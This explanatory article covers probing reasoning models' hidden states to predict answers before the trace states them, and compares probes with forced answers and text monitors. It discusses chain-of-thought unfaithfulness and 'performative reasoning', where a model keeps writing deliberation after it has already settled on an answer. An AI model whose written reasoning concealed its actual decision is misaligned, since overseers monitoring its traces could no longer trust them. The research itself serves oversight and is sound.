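# Decoding a reasoning model's eventual answer from its hidden states mid-trace

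## How an answer is read from an unfinished reasoning trace

A reasoning model is a language model that writes a long working text, its reasoning trace, between a question and its answer. Anyone can download DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, two such models, and inspect their inner workings. In the trace, the model may propose an answer, recheck it in a passage that opens with "wait", try another method and only then conclude. Researchers have found that a small classifier can sometimes predict the eventual answer well before the trace states it, using the model's hidden states (the numbers it computes internally) rather than its words. It is unclear whether the text after that point can still change the answer, merely confirms it, or has no effect on it.

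*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* by Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) includes a word problem about an imaginary country where 30% of people own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The task is to find the percentage of all people who have at least four, and the options include (B) 24% and (D) 7.2%. An invented reasoning trace for this problem might read, "24% have at least four, so the answer is 24%. Wait, that is 24% of the owners. 0.24 × 0.3 = 0.072. The answer is (D)." If the trace is stopped right after the first "24%", what could anyone already know about (D), and how?

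### Hidden states, and text as working memory

The model handles text as tokens, each a word or a piece of one, and writes them one at a time. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which computes a new version of the vector. The version at one layer for one token is called a hidden state. Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, has 32 layers and hidden states of 2,560 numbers (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026, *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*), so a trace of 1,000 tokens produces 32,000 hidden states. The model uses the last layer's hidden state at the latest token to compute a probability for every possible next token. It then draws one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

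Within each layer, a token's vector also takes in information from earlier tokens but never from later ones, so the hidden state at the 500th token reflects the question and everything up to that token. It can hold a result that the text has not stated, and later tokens can use that result. But information only moves from lower layers to higher ones. What layer 20 computes at one token reaches later tokens from layer 21 on, so an unwritten calculation eventually runs out of layers. Writing "0.072" into the trace feeds the number back in at the first layer, so every layer can process it when the model computes the next token.

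This is why written text also serves as working memory. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, compare the model to a person in front of a whiteboard whose memory resets every ten seconds and who may add one word per interval. In their notation,

S₍ₖ₊₁₎ = S₍ₖ₎ ⊕ M(S₍ₖ₎),

where S₍ₖ₎ is the text so far, M is the model and ⊕ appends the new token. The software that runs these models does keep earlier vectors in a cache to save time, but the cache holds nothing that the model could not recompute from the tokens.

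Hidden states contain what the model has computed from the question and the text so far, and nothing independent of them. They don't fully determine the eventual answer, because the model usually samples its next token at random, so the same unfinished trace can end in different answers.

An early experiment fits the working-memory picture. Lanham and colleagues replaced the trace with strings of dots of various lengths, and accuracy did not rise. Extra tokens alone did not help that model, so any benefit from the trace had to come from its content.

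A reasoning trace can serve as a model's working memory without explaining how the model reaches its answer. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, in which each term depends on all the earlier ones. A program that stores 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 needs those values to compute the next term, 42, but the list doesn't show the arithmetic. The program would work equally well if it stored every value with ten added and subtracted the ten before use. Similarly, a sentence such as "I need to reconsider this approach" might serve the model as something other than reconsideration, though they offer this only as a possibility, without an experiment to show that it happens. Lanham and colleagues found that paraphrasing the trace left performance about the same, which would be unlikely if the exact phrasing carried a hidden code. Their traces were about four sentences long, so the test is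 weak evidence about today's much longer ones.

### The linear probe

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property from hidden states, while the model itself stays fixed. A linear probe, the simplest kind, takes a weighted sum of one hidden state's entries, adds a constant and squeezes the result into a probability:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), with sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

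Here h is the hidden state, w the list of weights and b the constant. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, use this form, after rescaling each entry of h. To see it work, take an invented hidden state of three numbers, h = (1.0, −0.5, 2.0), with w = (0.8, 0.4, 0.6) and b = −0.5. Then

w·h = 0.8 − 0.2 + 1.2 = 1.8,

w·h + b = 1.3, and p = 1 / (1 + e⁻¹·³) ≈ 0.79.

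If the property is "the model will eventually answer (D)", the probe gives that a 79% chance.

To learn the weights from examples, a researcher lets the model finish many traces, records each eventual answer, and takes hidden states from earlier in those traces. The researcher then adjusts w and b until p is high where the property holds and low where it does not. For a question with four options, the probe has one set of weights per option and rescales the four scores to add up to one. Some researchers use a small neural network instead of the weighted sum. Others use an attention probe, which first takes a learned weighted average over the hidden states of many tokens.

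### What a probe's score has to beat

With thousands of weights, a probe can memorise many of its training examples, so its score on them is little evidence of how well it would predict answers to new questions. Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore divide the questions into five groups and score each group with a probe trained only on the other four. They keep all the hidden states from a question in the same group because neighbouring states in a trace are strongly correlated. If the states were split at random, token 300 could be in the training set and token 301 in the test set, and the probe could predict the answer correctly by recognising the question.

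A probe's score can only be judged against a baseline, a point *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) illustrates with a hypothetical probe that scores 87.8. Guessing gets 25% on a balanced four-option test, but if 88% of a model's intermediate answers are correct, a probe that labels every one "correct" gets 88% without learning anything. For two-way predictions, many researchers instead report AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 no matter how unbalanced the data is. Belinkov also describes a more demanding comparison with the same probe trained on a randomized copy of the model, because a classifier can recover a surprising amount even from random features.

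Decoding an answer from a reasoning trace also requires comparison with a baseline that uses only the trace's text. *Why2Speak* (2026) points out that a hidden state from the end of the reasoning may simply contain information copied from what the model has written. If the trace already says "the answer is (D)", decoding (D) from the hidden state doesn't show that the state contains anything beyond the text.

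A probe can pass all this and still succeed because of its own capacity. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tests for this using part-of-speech tagging, which labels words as nouns, verbs and so on. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary gets a random label that stays the same at every occurrence, so a probe can succeed only by memorising. The paper defines selectivity as accuracy on the real labels minus accuracy on the random ones. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real labels and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. Accuracy on the real labels alone would not have distinguished the two probes. Low selectivity does not prove that the hidden states lack the information. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), it leaves open whether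 the probe used the relevant structure or something spurious.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but objects to Hewitt and Liang's design. Their control gives each word a fixed random label, so a word like "love" must always be a noun or always a verb, which makes the task rather trivial and unlike real language. Belinkov adds that the method suits properties of single words and that it is unclear how to extend it to whole sentences. Predicting whether a reasoning trace will end in (D) is even further from the single-word case.

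Mehrafarin and Konstas use a probe to predict whether a hidden state will produce the correct answer when transplanted into a run of the same model that is instructed to answer directly. Transplants from early in the trace succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position. To control for this, they also trained probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position, which leaves position as the only useful clue. On LLaMA 3.1 8B, the control probes averaged an AUROC of 0.55 and the real ones 0.84, so position accounts for little of the real probes' score.

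### Three ways to ask what the model would answer now

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applies three methods to the same partial traces: a probe, a forced answer and a text monitor. The forced answer is the one the model gives when its trace is cut off and it has to answer at once. The text monitor is a second language model that reads the partial trace and names the answer, if any, that the trace indicates.

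Forced answering is the oldest of the three methods in this line of work. Lanham and colleagues used it in 2023 to look for post-hoc reasoning, which a model produces after the conclusion has already been established. They used a 175-billion-parameter assistant that well predates current reasoning models, and sampled 100 short traces for each question in eight multiple-choice sets. They cut every trace before the first sentence and after each sentence, and then asked "Given all of the above, what's the single, most likely answer?" They measured how often the model's answer matched the one it gave after the full trace.

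How often the written reasoning changed the answer depended heavily on the task. On two sets of grade-school science questions and one set of elementary science questions, it changed the answer less than 10% of the time. On AQuA, the algebra set that contains the television problem, it changed the answer more than 60% of the time. Answers on LogiQA, a set of logic questions, depended on the written reasoning more than those on any other set except AQuA, even though writing it out raised accuracy by only about one percentage point.

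Counting matches throws away information, since an answer at 90% and one at 50% may both count as the same answer. *LIFT* (2025) uses a graded version, the drop in the log-probability of the answer when a step and everything after it disappear:

drop = log p(answer | question, full trace) − log p(answer | question, trace before the step).

Suppose answer (D) has probability 0.95 after the full trace and 0.90 after the trace is cut short. Its log probability (natural log) then drops by about 0.05. If the probability after the cut is 0.50 instead, the drop is about 0.64. A small drop suggests that the text before the cut already settles the answer.

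A forced answer measures what the model can produce from the partial trace under a particular prompt, which is slightly different from what it had worked out when the trace was cut. Boppana and colleagues note that the model gets a few more passes through all its layers before the answer appears, so it can still combine information. The interruption may also make the answer worse. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) warns that a request for only the answer may trigger different processing from ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

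The text monitor needs no access to the model's internals. Boppana and colleagues give Gemini 2.5 Flash the question and the partial trace, and it returns one of the four options or "N/A" if the text so far does not indicate an answer. They include "N/A" because a capable monitor could solve the television problem by itself, and its own solution would not show what the trace indicates. Because the monitor and the probe work from the same words, a gap between them reflects the difference between what the model has computed from those words and what another reader finds stated in them. A monitor that answers "N/A" too readily will make that difference look bigger than it is.

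### What the probe is predicting

"Reading the answer early" can refer to at least three prediction problems, and the television example shows how they differ. The table gives the correct label for each problem at two points in the invented trace.

| Target | Just after "24%" | Just after "0.072" |
|---|---|---|
| Which answer will the model eventually give? | (D) | (D) |
| Is the answer it has just reached correct? | No | Yes |
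| Is that answer provisional or final? | Provisional | Final |

Boppana and colleagues train probes to predict which answer the model will give, right or wrong, so they need no answer key. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) train probes to predict whether an intermediate answer is correct. They split a trace where words such as "wait" or "alternatively" start a new line of reasoning, find the intermediate answer in each stretch, and have another language model compare it with the true solution. Scalena and colleagues study whether an answer is provisional or final. According to Han and colleagues' summary, they find a sharp boundary at which the model commits to an answer, and a probe can detect this boundary in the hidden states.

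A probe's success at predicting one target does not show that it can predict another. If the model had stopped at 24%, the labels there would have been (B), incorrect and final, so a high score from a finality probe would have been correct even though the answer was wrong. Han and colleagues also point out that just before a model writes the name of an option, its hidden state must contain the information needed to write that name. A probe may therefore detect the option that comes next in the text, here (B), which its user then mistakes for the eventual answer.

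### Decodable, preferred, stable, unaffected by later text

If a probe does find (D) early, people tend to make four different claims based on that finding: the answer is decodable, the model itself prefers it, the preference is stable, and later text has no effect on it. Here are invented readings from a longer trace on the same problem, which ends in (D) after ten steps.

| Step | Probe's probability for (D) | Forced-answer probability for (D) |
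|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 8 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

Assume that (B) leads the forced answer at steps 2 and 6.

An answer is decodable at step 2 if the probe does better there than a stated baseline across many held-out questions. One trace cannot establish this, even if the probe assigns the answer a high probability. Even a solid result depends on both the hidden states and the probe. Belinkov stresses that the model and the probe learn separately, and that good probe performance does not show whether the model uses the information the probe found. At step 2, the hidden states might encode the 30%, the 24% and the phrase "all the people", and the probe might have learned that traces with these features usually end in the product. The model still gives 24% if it is made to answer at that step.

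The forced answer is the appropriate test of whether the model itself favors (D), because it is the model's own output, though the caveats above apply. In the table, it first favors (D) at step 4. Better evidence would come from altering the hidden state along the direction the probe uses and checking whether the answer changes accordingly.

The preference is gone by step 6, so step 4 was not yet commitment, the state in which the model prefers its eventual answer from then until the end of the trace. To claim that a preference is stable, a researcher needs forced answers at every later step. In this trace, those answers would place the start of commitment somewhere after step 6. Some researchers look for the step with the largest jump in forced-answer confidence. Forced answers along one trace describe only that trace. Other continuations from step 8 might switch away from (D), and a researcher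 would have to sample many of them to find out how often. Boppana and colleagues consider such resampling an effective causal tool, but say it can take a prohibitive amount of compute for very large models and long traces.

The claim that later text has no effect is by far the hardest to support. Cutting the trace at step 8 and still getting (D) shows that steps 9 and 10 were not necessary for (D), but they may still have influenced the answer in the uncut run. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes a route from the question through the trace to the answer from a shortcut that skips the trace. The same logic applies to early and late parts of one trace. If each leads to (D), removing either one doesn't change the answer. Steps 9 and 10 may also have been a real check that found no mistake, in which case the table would look the same as if they had checked nothing.

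Telling them apart requires changing the later text and watching the answer. Lanham and colleagues did a version of this with their short traces, inserting a mistake in one sentence and letting the model continue from there. In the television problem, they changed 24% to 20%, and the model computed 6% and then chose option (C), 4.67%. They summarised both of their tests with a score that rises as answers change more often. Inserted mistakes scored higher than cuts on all eight question sets, with scores of 0.07 against 0.02 on the easiest science questions and 0.52 against 0.44 on AQuA. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because in the mistake test the model also regenerates the rest of the trace. But the pattern suggests that text the model didn't need could sometimes still change its answer.

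## Probes that predict whether an intermediate answer is correct

The invented television trace first reaches 24%, which is wrong, and then 7.2%, which is right. Zhang and colleagues found that a small probe trained on hidden states can often distinguish right intermediate answers like these from wrong ones. They make a stronger claim in their paper's title, that reasoning models know when they're right. But a probe could also succeed by detecting hard questions or using cues that are visible in the text, and their experiments rule out neither.

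### From traces to labelled answers

The traces came from six open models. Five are R1-Distill models, made by fine-tuning Llama and Qwen models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on text from DeepSeek-R1. The sixth, QwQ-32B, learned to reason through reinforcement learning. The questions came from four datasets: GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH (competition problems), AIME (a hard American school contest) and KnowLogic (multiple-choice logic puzzles).

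Zhang and colleagues started a new chunk of the trace at each "wait", "double-check", "another way" or similar phrase, and used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash model to extract and grade the answers. They merged chunks without an answer into the nearest chunk that had one. This produced 6,259 labelled examples from R1-Distill-Llama-8B's traces on 1,000 MATH training questions.

The probe reads one vector per chunk, the last layer's hidden state at the chunk's last token. By that point the model has usually written the answer that the probe grades. The probe could have one hidden layer of 16 or 32 units, or none, in which case it is linear. Zhang and colleagues kept the smallest probe among the ten settings that did best on validation data. It was linear in 15 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset.

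### Scores on new questions

Zhang and colleagues report that when the training and test questions came from the same dataset, every probe had an AUROC above 0.7, and the probe for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored above 0.9 on AIME. However, their transfer table lists an AUROC of only 0.67 for R1-Distill-Llama-8B on KnowLogic. The AIME score is based on only 104 intermediate answers to 25 problems, because the test set has just 30 problems and they discarded traces longer than 30,000 tokens.

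Accuracy can be misleading here too. The probe for QwQ-32B on GSM8K was right 83% of the time and accepted 99% of the correct answers, but it was very bad at rejecting incorrect ones.

Zhang and colleagues also measured calibration, which is how well the probe's probabilities match the share of answers that are correct. Expected calibration error is the average gap between the mean prediction and the share correct, across groups of predictions with similar probabilities. If a probe gives 80% to a hundred answers and 73 of them are correct, the gap is 0.07. Three of their 24 calibration errors exceed 0.1 and another three round to 0.10, though they describe the errors as below 0.1.

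| Calibration error | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

Most of these calibration errors are small, but a probe can have low calibration error without being able to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. If 77% of the answers in a dataset are correct, a probe that gives every answer a 77% chance of being correct is perfectly calibrated.

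Transfer between datasets is a harder test. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the MATH probe scored 0.83 on GSM8K, about the same as GSM8K's own probe (0.82), and the GSM8K probe scored 0.80 on MATH, against 0.84 for MATH's own. On KnowLogic, a logic dataset, the GSM8K probe fell to 0.56 and the MATH probe to 0.63. KnowLogic's own probe scored only 0.67, so poor transfer may explain only part of the drop. In the other direction, the KnowLogic probe still scored 0.77 on GSM8K and 0.74 on MATH, but its calibration error rose to 0.17 and 0.19. So the probes can still rank answers in some unfamiliar settings where their probabilities are badly off. This also happens within mathematics, where the MATH probe scored 0.76 on AIME with a calibration error of 0.28.

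### Before the answer is written

Zhang and colleagues also trained a probe to predict, from earlier in each chunk, whether the next intermediate answer would be correct. The probe used R1-Distill-Llama-8B's hidden states at the ends of paragraphs in the model's MATH traces. Accuracy peaked at 79%. It was 14 points lower a tenth of the way through the chunk, 10 points lower halfway through and 5 points lower 95% of the way through. Most of the improvement came in the first and last tenths of the chunk.

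About 77% of this model's intermediate answers in the MATH training set were correct. If the test set is similar, always predicting "correct" would beat the probe's accuracies (65%, 69%, 74% and 79%) until almost the end of the chunk. The probe's training gave extra weight to the rarer wrong answers, which can lower accuracy even when the probe ranks answers well. AUROC is therefore the better measure, and it also rose toward the answer.

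A second problem is that chunks often start partway through the trace, after the model has already reached an answer. If the model has reached 7.2% and then writes "wait, let me double-check", its next answer will probably be 7.2% again. A probe applied to the first paragraph of the recheck can therefore do well by judging whether the earlier answer is correct. Testing only the first chunk of each trace, or only chunks whose answer differs from the previous one, would give better evidence that the hidden states contain information about an answer the model has not yet reached.

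### The comparison with a non-reasoning model

The same method worked much worse on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which shares a base model with R1-Distill-Llama-8B but does not write long reasoning traces. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on long traces may make a model better at verifying its own answers.

The two setups differ in other ways, though. The instruct model writes one short solution per question, so its probe had one example per question to learn from, compared with about six for the reasoning model's probe. To make the comparison fairer, Zhang and colleagues also scored the reasoning model's probe on final answers alone. Even then, that probe reads a state at the end of a long trace, in which the model may have reached the same answer several times by different methods, while the instruct model's probe reads a state at the end of a short solution. The gap could come from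 the amount of evidence in the text. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether a text-only classifier would show the same gap.

### Is the probe reading the difficulty of the question?

Suppose a model gets nearly all easy questions right and most hard ones wrong. A probe that detects only difficulty will then score well without any information about how a particular attempt is going. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, makes this precise by splitting AUROC, which compares correct answers with incorrect ones, into two parts:

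overall AUROC = λ × (AUROC within questions) + (1 − λ) × (AUROC between questions).

Here λ is the share of correct–incorrect pairs in which both answers are to the same question. A score that depends only on the question has a within-question AUROC of exactly 0.5, because it gives both answers in a pair the same value. If a dataset has one answer per question, λ is zero and the overall AUROC includes no within-question comparisons.

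Zhang and colleagues have several answers per question, but this does little to stop the AUROC from depending on comparisons between different questions. R1-Distill-Llama-8B's MATH test set has 3,380 intermediate answers to 491 questions, about seven each. If 77% are correct, they form about two million correct–incorrect pairs. Seven answers to one question can form at most 12 such pairs, so if every question had seven, at most about 5,900 pairs, or 0.3% of the total, would be between answers to the same question. An uneven spread of answers across questions would raise that share somewhat, but it would still be small.

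Problem difficulty alone can produce a high AUROC. Bulut scored each of 192,315 public DeepSeek-R1 answers by how often the model's other attempts at the same problem were correct. This score uses nothing from the trace itself, and its AUROC was 0.873, well within the range that researchers report for hidden-state probes.

Bulut then closely reconstructed an experiment from *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025), in which a linear probe predicted eventual correctness after only a few tokens of reasoning. The reconstruction used 128 MATH problems with 256 attempts each by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. After four tokens, the probe had an overall AUROC of 0.849, but its AUROC for separating correct from incorrect attempts at the same problem was 0.496, about chance. Probes designed for same-problem comparisons later detected a small signal, with a best average AUROC of 0.556.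 The signal was clearest in three of the 22 problems in that test.

This is strong evidence against reading much into probes on the first few tokens, but weaker evidence against Zhang and colleagues' probe, which reads the state after the model has written an answer. Bulut predicts that controlling for difficulty would substantially lower that probe's scores too, but has not tested this.

### Is it reading cues in the visible text?

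Wrong answers may follow long, hesitant traces full of backtracking, so a probe could predict correctness by detecting features in the hidden states that are also visible in the text. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, compared a hidden-state probe with a classifier given only eleven features of the text, such as the number of sentences and how often the model verified or backtracked. Both predicted whether the model's final answers to hard mathematics problems were correct. The probe scored 0.81 on both the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, while the text classifier scored 0.78 and 0.77 respectively. The difference was statistically detectable but smaller than the 0.05 minimum they had set in advance.

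By contrast, *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports an AUROC gap of 0.20 between hidden states and surface features of the text, across nine models. Such a gap depends heavily on how good the text baseline is. Subhnil and colleagues found that even with the same eleven features, a logistic regression did worse than their more flexible classifier. In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, the probe beat the best baseline by more than 0.21 after eight tokens, but that baseline used only length and the model's uncertainty about its next token, and one that also used the words could do much better.

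### Two answers to the same question

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) tests both explanations in one model, Ouro-RLTT. The model has 2.6 billion parameters and is "looped", meaning it runs the same 48 layers four times for each token. The probe reads hidden states from all four passes. Kirin gave the model synthetic logic questions with the options True, False and Unknown, sampled four answers to each, and kept only answers that had not stated a conclusion within their first 48 tokens, so that the probe would not be grading a conclusion the model had already written.

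On the first set of questions, a probe on those 48 tokens predicted eventual correctness with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's own token probabilities. Prompt length and the number of proof steps the question required reached 0.686 by themselves, so the hidden states' advantage is smaller than the comparison with token probabilities suggests.

Kirin then generated 1,164 new, harder questions and included difficulty in the baseline from the start. The baseline combined token probabilities with six facts about the question, including the length of its proof. The baseline also included which option was correct, which nobody would know for a new question. The text reader in the table is DeBERTa, a language model that Kirin fine-tuned to predict correctness from the prompt and the same 48 tokens. The last column shows how often each method ranked the correct answer above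 an incorrect answer to the same question.

| Predictor | AUROC across questions | Correct ranking within a question |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities and question facts | 0.681 | 52% |
| Hidden states | 0.683 | 74% |
| Both combined | 0.734 | 69% |
| Fine-tuned text reader | 0.701 | 72% |

Across questions, the baseline did as well as the hidden states. Combining them added 0.053 (95% interval −0.006 to 0.109), so it is unclear whether the hidden states add anything. When comparing two answers to the same question, the probe ranked 74% of 73 pairs correctly, while the baseline was close to guessing. Difficulty can't explain the probe's result because it is the same for both answers.

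At least on this set, a classifier can make the prediction from the visible text. The fine-tuned reader nearly matched the probe within questions, and a much simpler classifier based on word and character frequencies got 75%. The comparison was less clear on the first set. The fine-tuned reader matched the probe there (0.770), but when Kirin labelled each trace by its first final answer instead of its last, the reader fell to 0.523 while the probe stayed at 0.777.

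The probe may mostly be detecting attempts that will reach an answer early. In 78% of same-question pairs in the second set, the wrong answer came earlier in its trace than the correct answer did in its own. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly, but only 52% of the rest. Kirin ran this check after seeing the main result, so it needs a fresh test. The within-question result also didn't clearly carry over to GSM8K (53% of pairs) or to another model in the same family (57%), since both intervals include chance.

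### Whether the model "knows"

Even a signal that survived all these controls would show only what a probe can extract. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, object that Zhang and colleagues never altered the hidden states to see whether the correctness signal affects the model's reasoning. Zhang and colleagues did save about 24% of tokens by stopping the model when their probe rated an intermediate answer as likely correct, but a program outside the model used the signal to do this.

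Nwadike and colleagues did test whether a model uses the information that probes detect. They trained a 3-million-parameter model from scratch on a number puzzle, which rules out memorisation of public test questions. Linear probes predicted final correctness with an AUROC of about 0.94 by the end of the trace. But shifting the hidden states along the probes' directions at all 22 attention heads (the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens) corrected 3 of 256 answers and made 7 wrong. The best result from other ways of choosing the direction was 5 corrected and 3 made wrong. The model is tiny, and the failed intervention doesn't prove that the information goes unused, but it does mean that a high AUROC is poor evidence that a model uses it.

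The probes also miss many errors that a model with reliable knowledge of its own correctness should catch. Subhnil and colleagues identified wrong traces in which the model could still have reached the right answer until one particular step. For the 8-billion-parameter model, their probe gave 81% of these traces at least a 50% chance of being correct, even after reading the whole trace.

### Correctness without the answer

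A correctness probe outputs one number, an estimate of the chance that an answer is right. In the television problem, a score of 0.9 at the second sentence might mean that the hidden state already contains 7.2%. It might equally mean that the problem looks easy and the model usually solves easy problems. In that case, the hidden state might not distinguish (D) from (B), and the model may not have done the multiplication yet.

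Kirin found some information in the hidden states about whether an attempt would succeed, but could not detect which answer the attempt would reach. On the first set of logic questions, the 48-token states predicted whether the model would be right, including when comparing answers to the same question (68% of 209 pairs). Kirin then trained a second probe on the same tokens to predict which option the model would choose. On 155 wrong answers, this probe picked the model's actual choice only 17% of the time and the correct option 70% of the time. For pairs of answers to the same question that ended in different options, it matched each answer to its own option 54% of the time, which is indistinguishable from guessing.

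## Decoding the eventual answer throughout a trace in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS

Boppana and colleagues studied DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion), both much larger than Kirin's models. Using a different kind of probe from Kirin's, they could often predict which option the model would choose, sometimes before the trace had begun. They conclude that on easy questions these models often settle on an answer early but keep writing as if they had not, while on hard questions the answer develops as they write. They also argue that written reconsideration tends to reflect real uncertainty, but their abstract overstates the evidence for this.

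The easy questions come from MMLU-Redux, a cleaned-up version of a popular test that covers 57 subjects and often requires little more than recall. Boppana and colleagues removed questions with known errors and held out 528 of the remaining 5,280 for testing. The hard questions come from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Every question has four options, so the probe only has to predict a letter.

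### The attention probe

Unlike a linear probe, an attention probe can draw on every token so far, and it learns which of them to rely on. The design comes from Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), who used it as a baseline in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* In symbols,

z = VH · softmax(qH).

H holds the hidden states at one layer, with one column per token. The list of weights q gives each token a relevance score, and a softmax turns these scores into positive weights that add up to one, with most of the weight on the highest scores. V contains one list of weights per answer option, so VH scores every option at every token. For each option, z contains the weighted average of its scores across tokens, and a second softmax turns these averages into probabilities.

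Here is an invented example with three tokens from the television problem and two of its options.

| Token | Relevance score | Weight | Score for (B) | Score for (D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "24%" | 0 | 0.045 | 1 | 0 |
| "owners" | 3 | 0.909 | 0 | 2 |
| "so" | 0 | 0.045 | 1 | −1 |

The average for (B) is 0.045 + 0.045 = 0.09, and for (D) it is 0.909 × 2 − 0.045 ≈ 1.77, so the probe predicts (D). A linear probe with the same option weights would use only the latest token, "so", and predict (B). The attention probe has the advantage of using more tokens, and it is hardly more complex. With four options, it has five lists of weights, while the linear probe has four.

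Boppana and colleagues trained one attention probe per layer to predict the model's eventual answer. During training they cut the traces at random points, so each probe had to predict the answer from unfinished traces of any length. They then ran the probes at every point of the test traces.

### Where the answer is held

To compare probes, Boppana and colleagues averaged accuracy over all positions in a trace and then over all questions. These are the scores of the best layers for R1 on MMLU-Redux.

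| Probe | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Attention probe | 87.98% |
| Linear probe on a single token | 31.85% |
| Attention probe trained on random labels | 28.24% |

A probe that averages 88% over the whole trace can't have performed poorly for long at the start. Even if it were perfect after an initial period at chance, that period could cover at most the first 16% of the trace.

The linear probe does barely better than guessing. Boppana and colleagues infer that the relevant information changes at particular tokens, which a probe has to find, and that R1 does not keep its answer in the hidden state of every token. R1 can still use this information because its layers can also draw on earlier tokens. The inference also fits with Zhang and colleagues' success with simple probes, which read the last token of a chunk, where the model had usually just written an answer. The linear probe here has to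 work at whatever token the trace has reached, such as a comma.

However, the linear probe may have failed partly because its training settings weren't tuned for it. Boppana and colleagues tried nine combinations of settings on the attention probe, with accuracy ranging from about 25% to 88%, and then trained the linear probe with the best one.

The attention probe's success also has two possible explanations. A few tokens may carry the answer clearly, or many tokens may each carry a faint clue that is detectable only when they are averaged. A linear probe on the plain average of all the hidden states, one of the designs in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026), could help distinguish these explanations. If it did about as well as the attention probe, picking out particular tokens would matter little. Boppana and colleagues compared attention with single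 tokens but not with a plain average.

The random-label probe is meant to check that the attention probe reads the answer from the model rather than computing it. It is a weak check because, when each question has an arbitrary label, a probe can only memorise the training set and will score at chance on new questions however powerful it is. Hewitt and Liang's control avoids this problem because the same words, with the same random labels, recur in the test set. A better argument is that the attention probe's five lists of weights are too small to store the history, law and medicine needed to answer hundreds of new questions. If the probe can predict those answers, most of the knowledge must come from R1.

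The probes also transferred to GPQA-Diamond without further training, reaching 67.77% for R1 and 50.74% for GPT-OSS. Fine-tuning on 19 GPQA questions improved neither score by more than about 0.2 points. In R1, the answer becomes decodable quite suddenly at around layer 20 and stays decodable up to layer 60. On MMLU-Redux, the better probes beat chance even on hidden states from the question, before R1 has written anything.

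### Probe, forced answer and text monitor

Boppana and colleagues forced an answer from R1 by closing the trace early and opening an answer field, so that the next token would normally be a letter. They then compared the probabilities of the four letters. They instructed the text monitor to treat a review of the options as neutral and to prefer "N/A" to an early guess.

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answer both match the eventual answer far more often than chance from the first step of the trace. So the model would often already give its eventual answer if made to answer early. When the probe and the forced answer disagree at the start of R1's traces, the forced answer matches the eventual answer more often. The monitor is much less accurate than both at first but catches up later.

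On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods start much lower and improve together. Boppana and colleagues describe the starting accuracy as around chance, but one of their comparisons suggests it is higher. At the start of R1's traces, the probe and the forced answer were both wrong about 40% of the time, whereas two independent random guesses would both be wrong 56% of the time. So R1 already leans towards its eventual answer on some of the hard questions.

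They use the term performative reasoning for text that continues like deliberation when the model is already confident of its answer but does not disclose it. They take the term from *Performative Thinking?* (2025), in which Palod, Valmeekam and colleagues trained small models on records of a maze-solving algorithm and found that the length of a model's trace only loosely followed how much work a maze required. *Drop the Act* (2026) defines "reasoning theater" more narrowly, as only the text after a model can already be made to give the correct answer.

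Boppana and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI company Goodfire, stress in a summary published by the company that "performative" does not mean deceptive. Their explanation is that training mainly rewards correct answers. Relevant and accurate text helps a model reach those answers, so traces tend to stay on topic, but the reward gives the model little reason to be brief or to announce its conclusion early. They also concede that if only accuracy matters, it may be rational for a model that is already, say, 90% confident to keep checking its answer.

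### The performativity rate

Boppana and colleagues first define performativity as the gap in accuracy between the monitor and one of the other two methods. Their performativity rate measures something slightly different, namely how much faster one accuracy curve rises than the other:

rate = average of |slope of probe accuracy − slope of monitor accuracy|.

They smooth both curves with a quadratic fit, take the slopes of each in twenty equal parts of the trace, and average the differences between the slopes. They also calculate the rate using forced answers instead of the probe.

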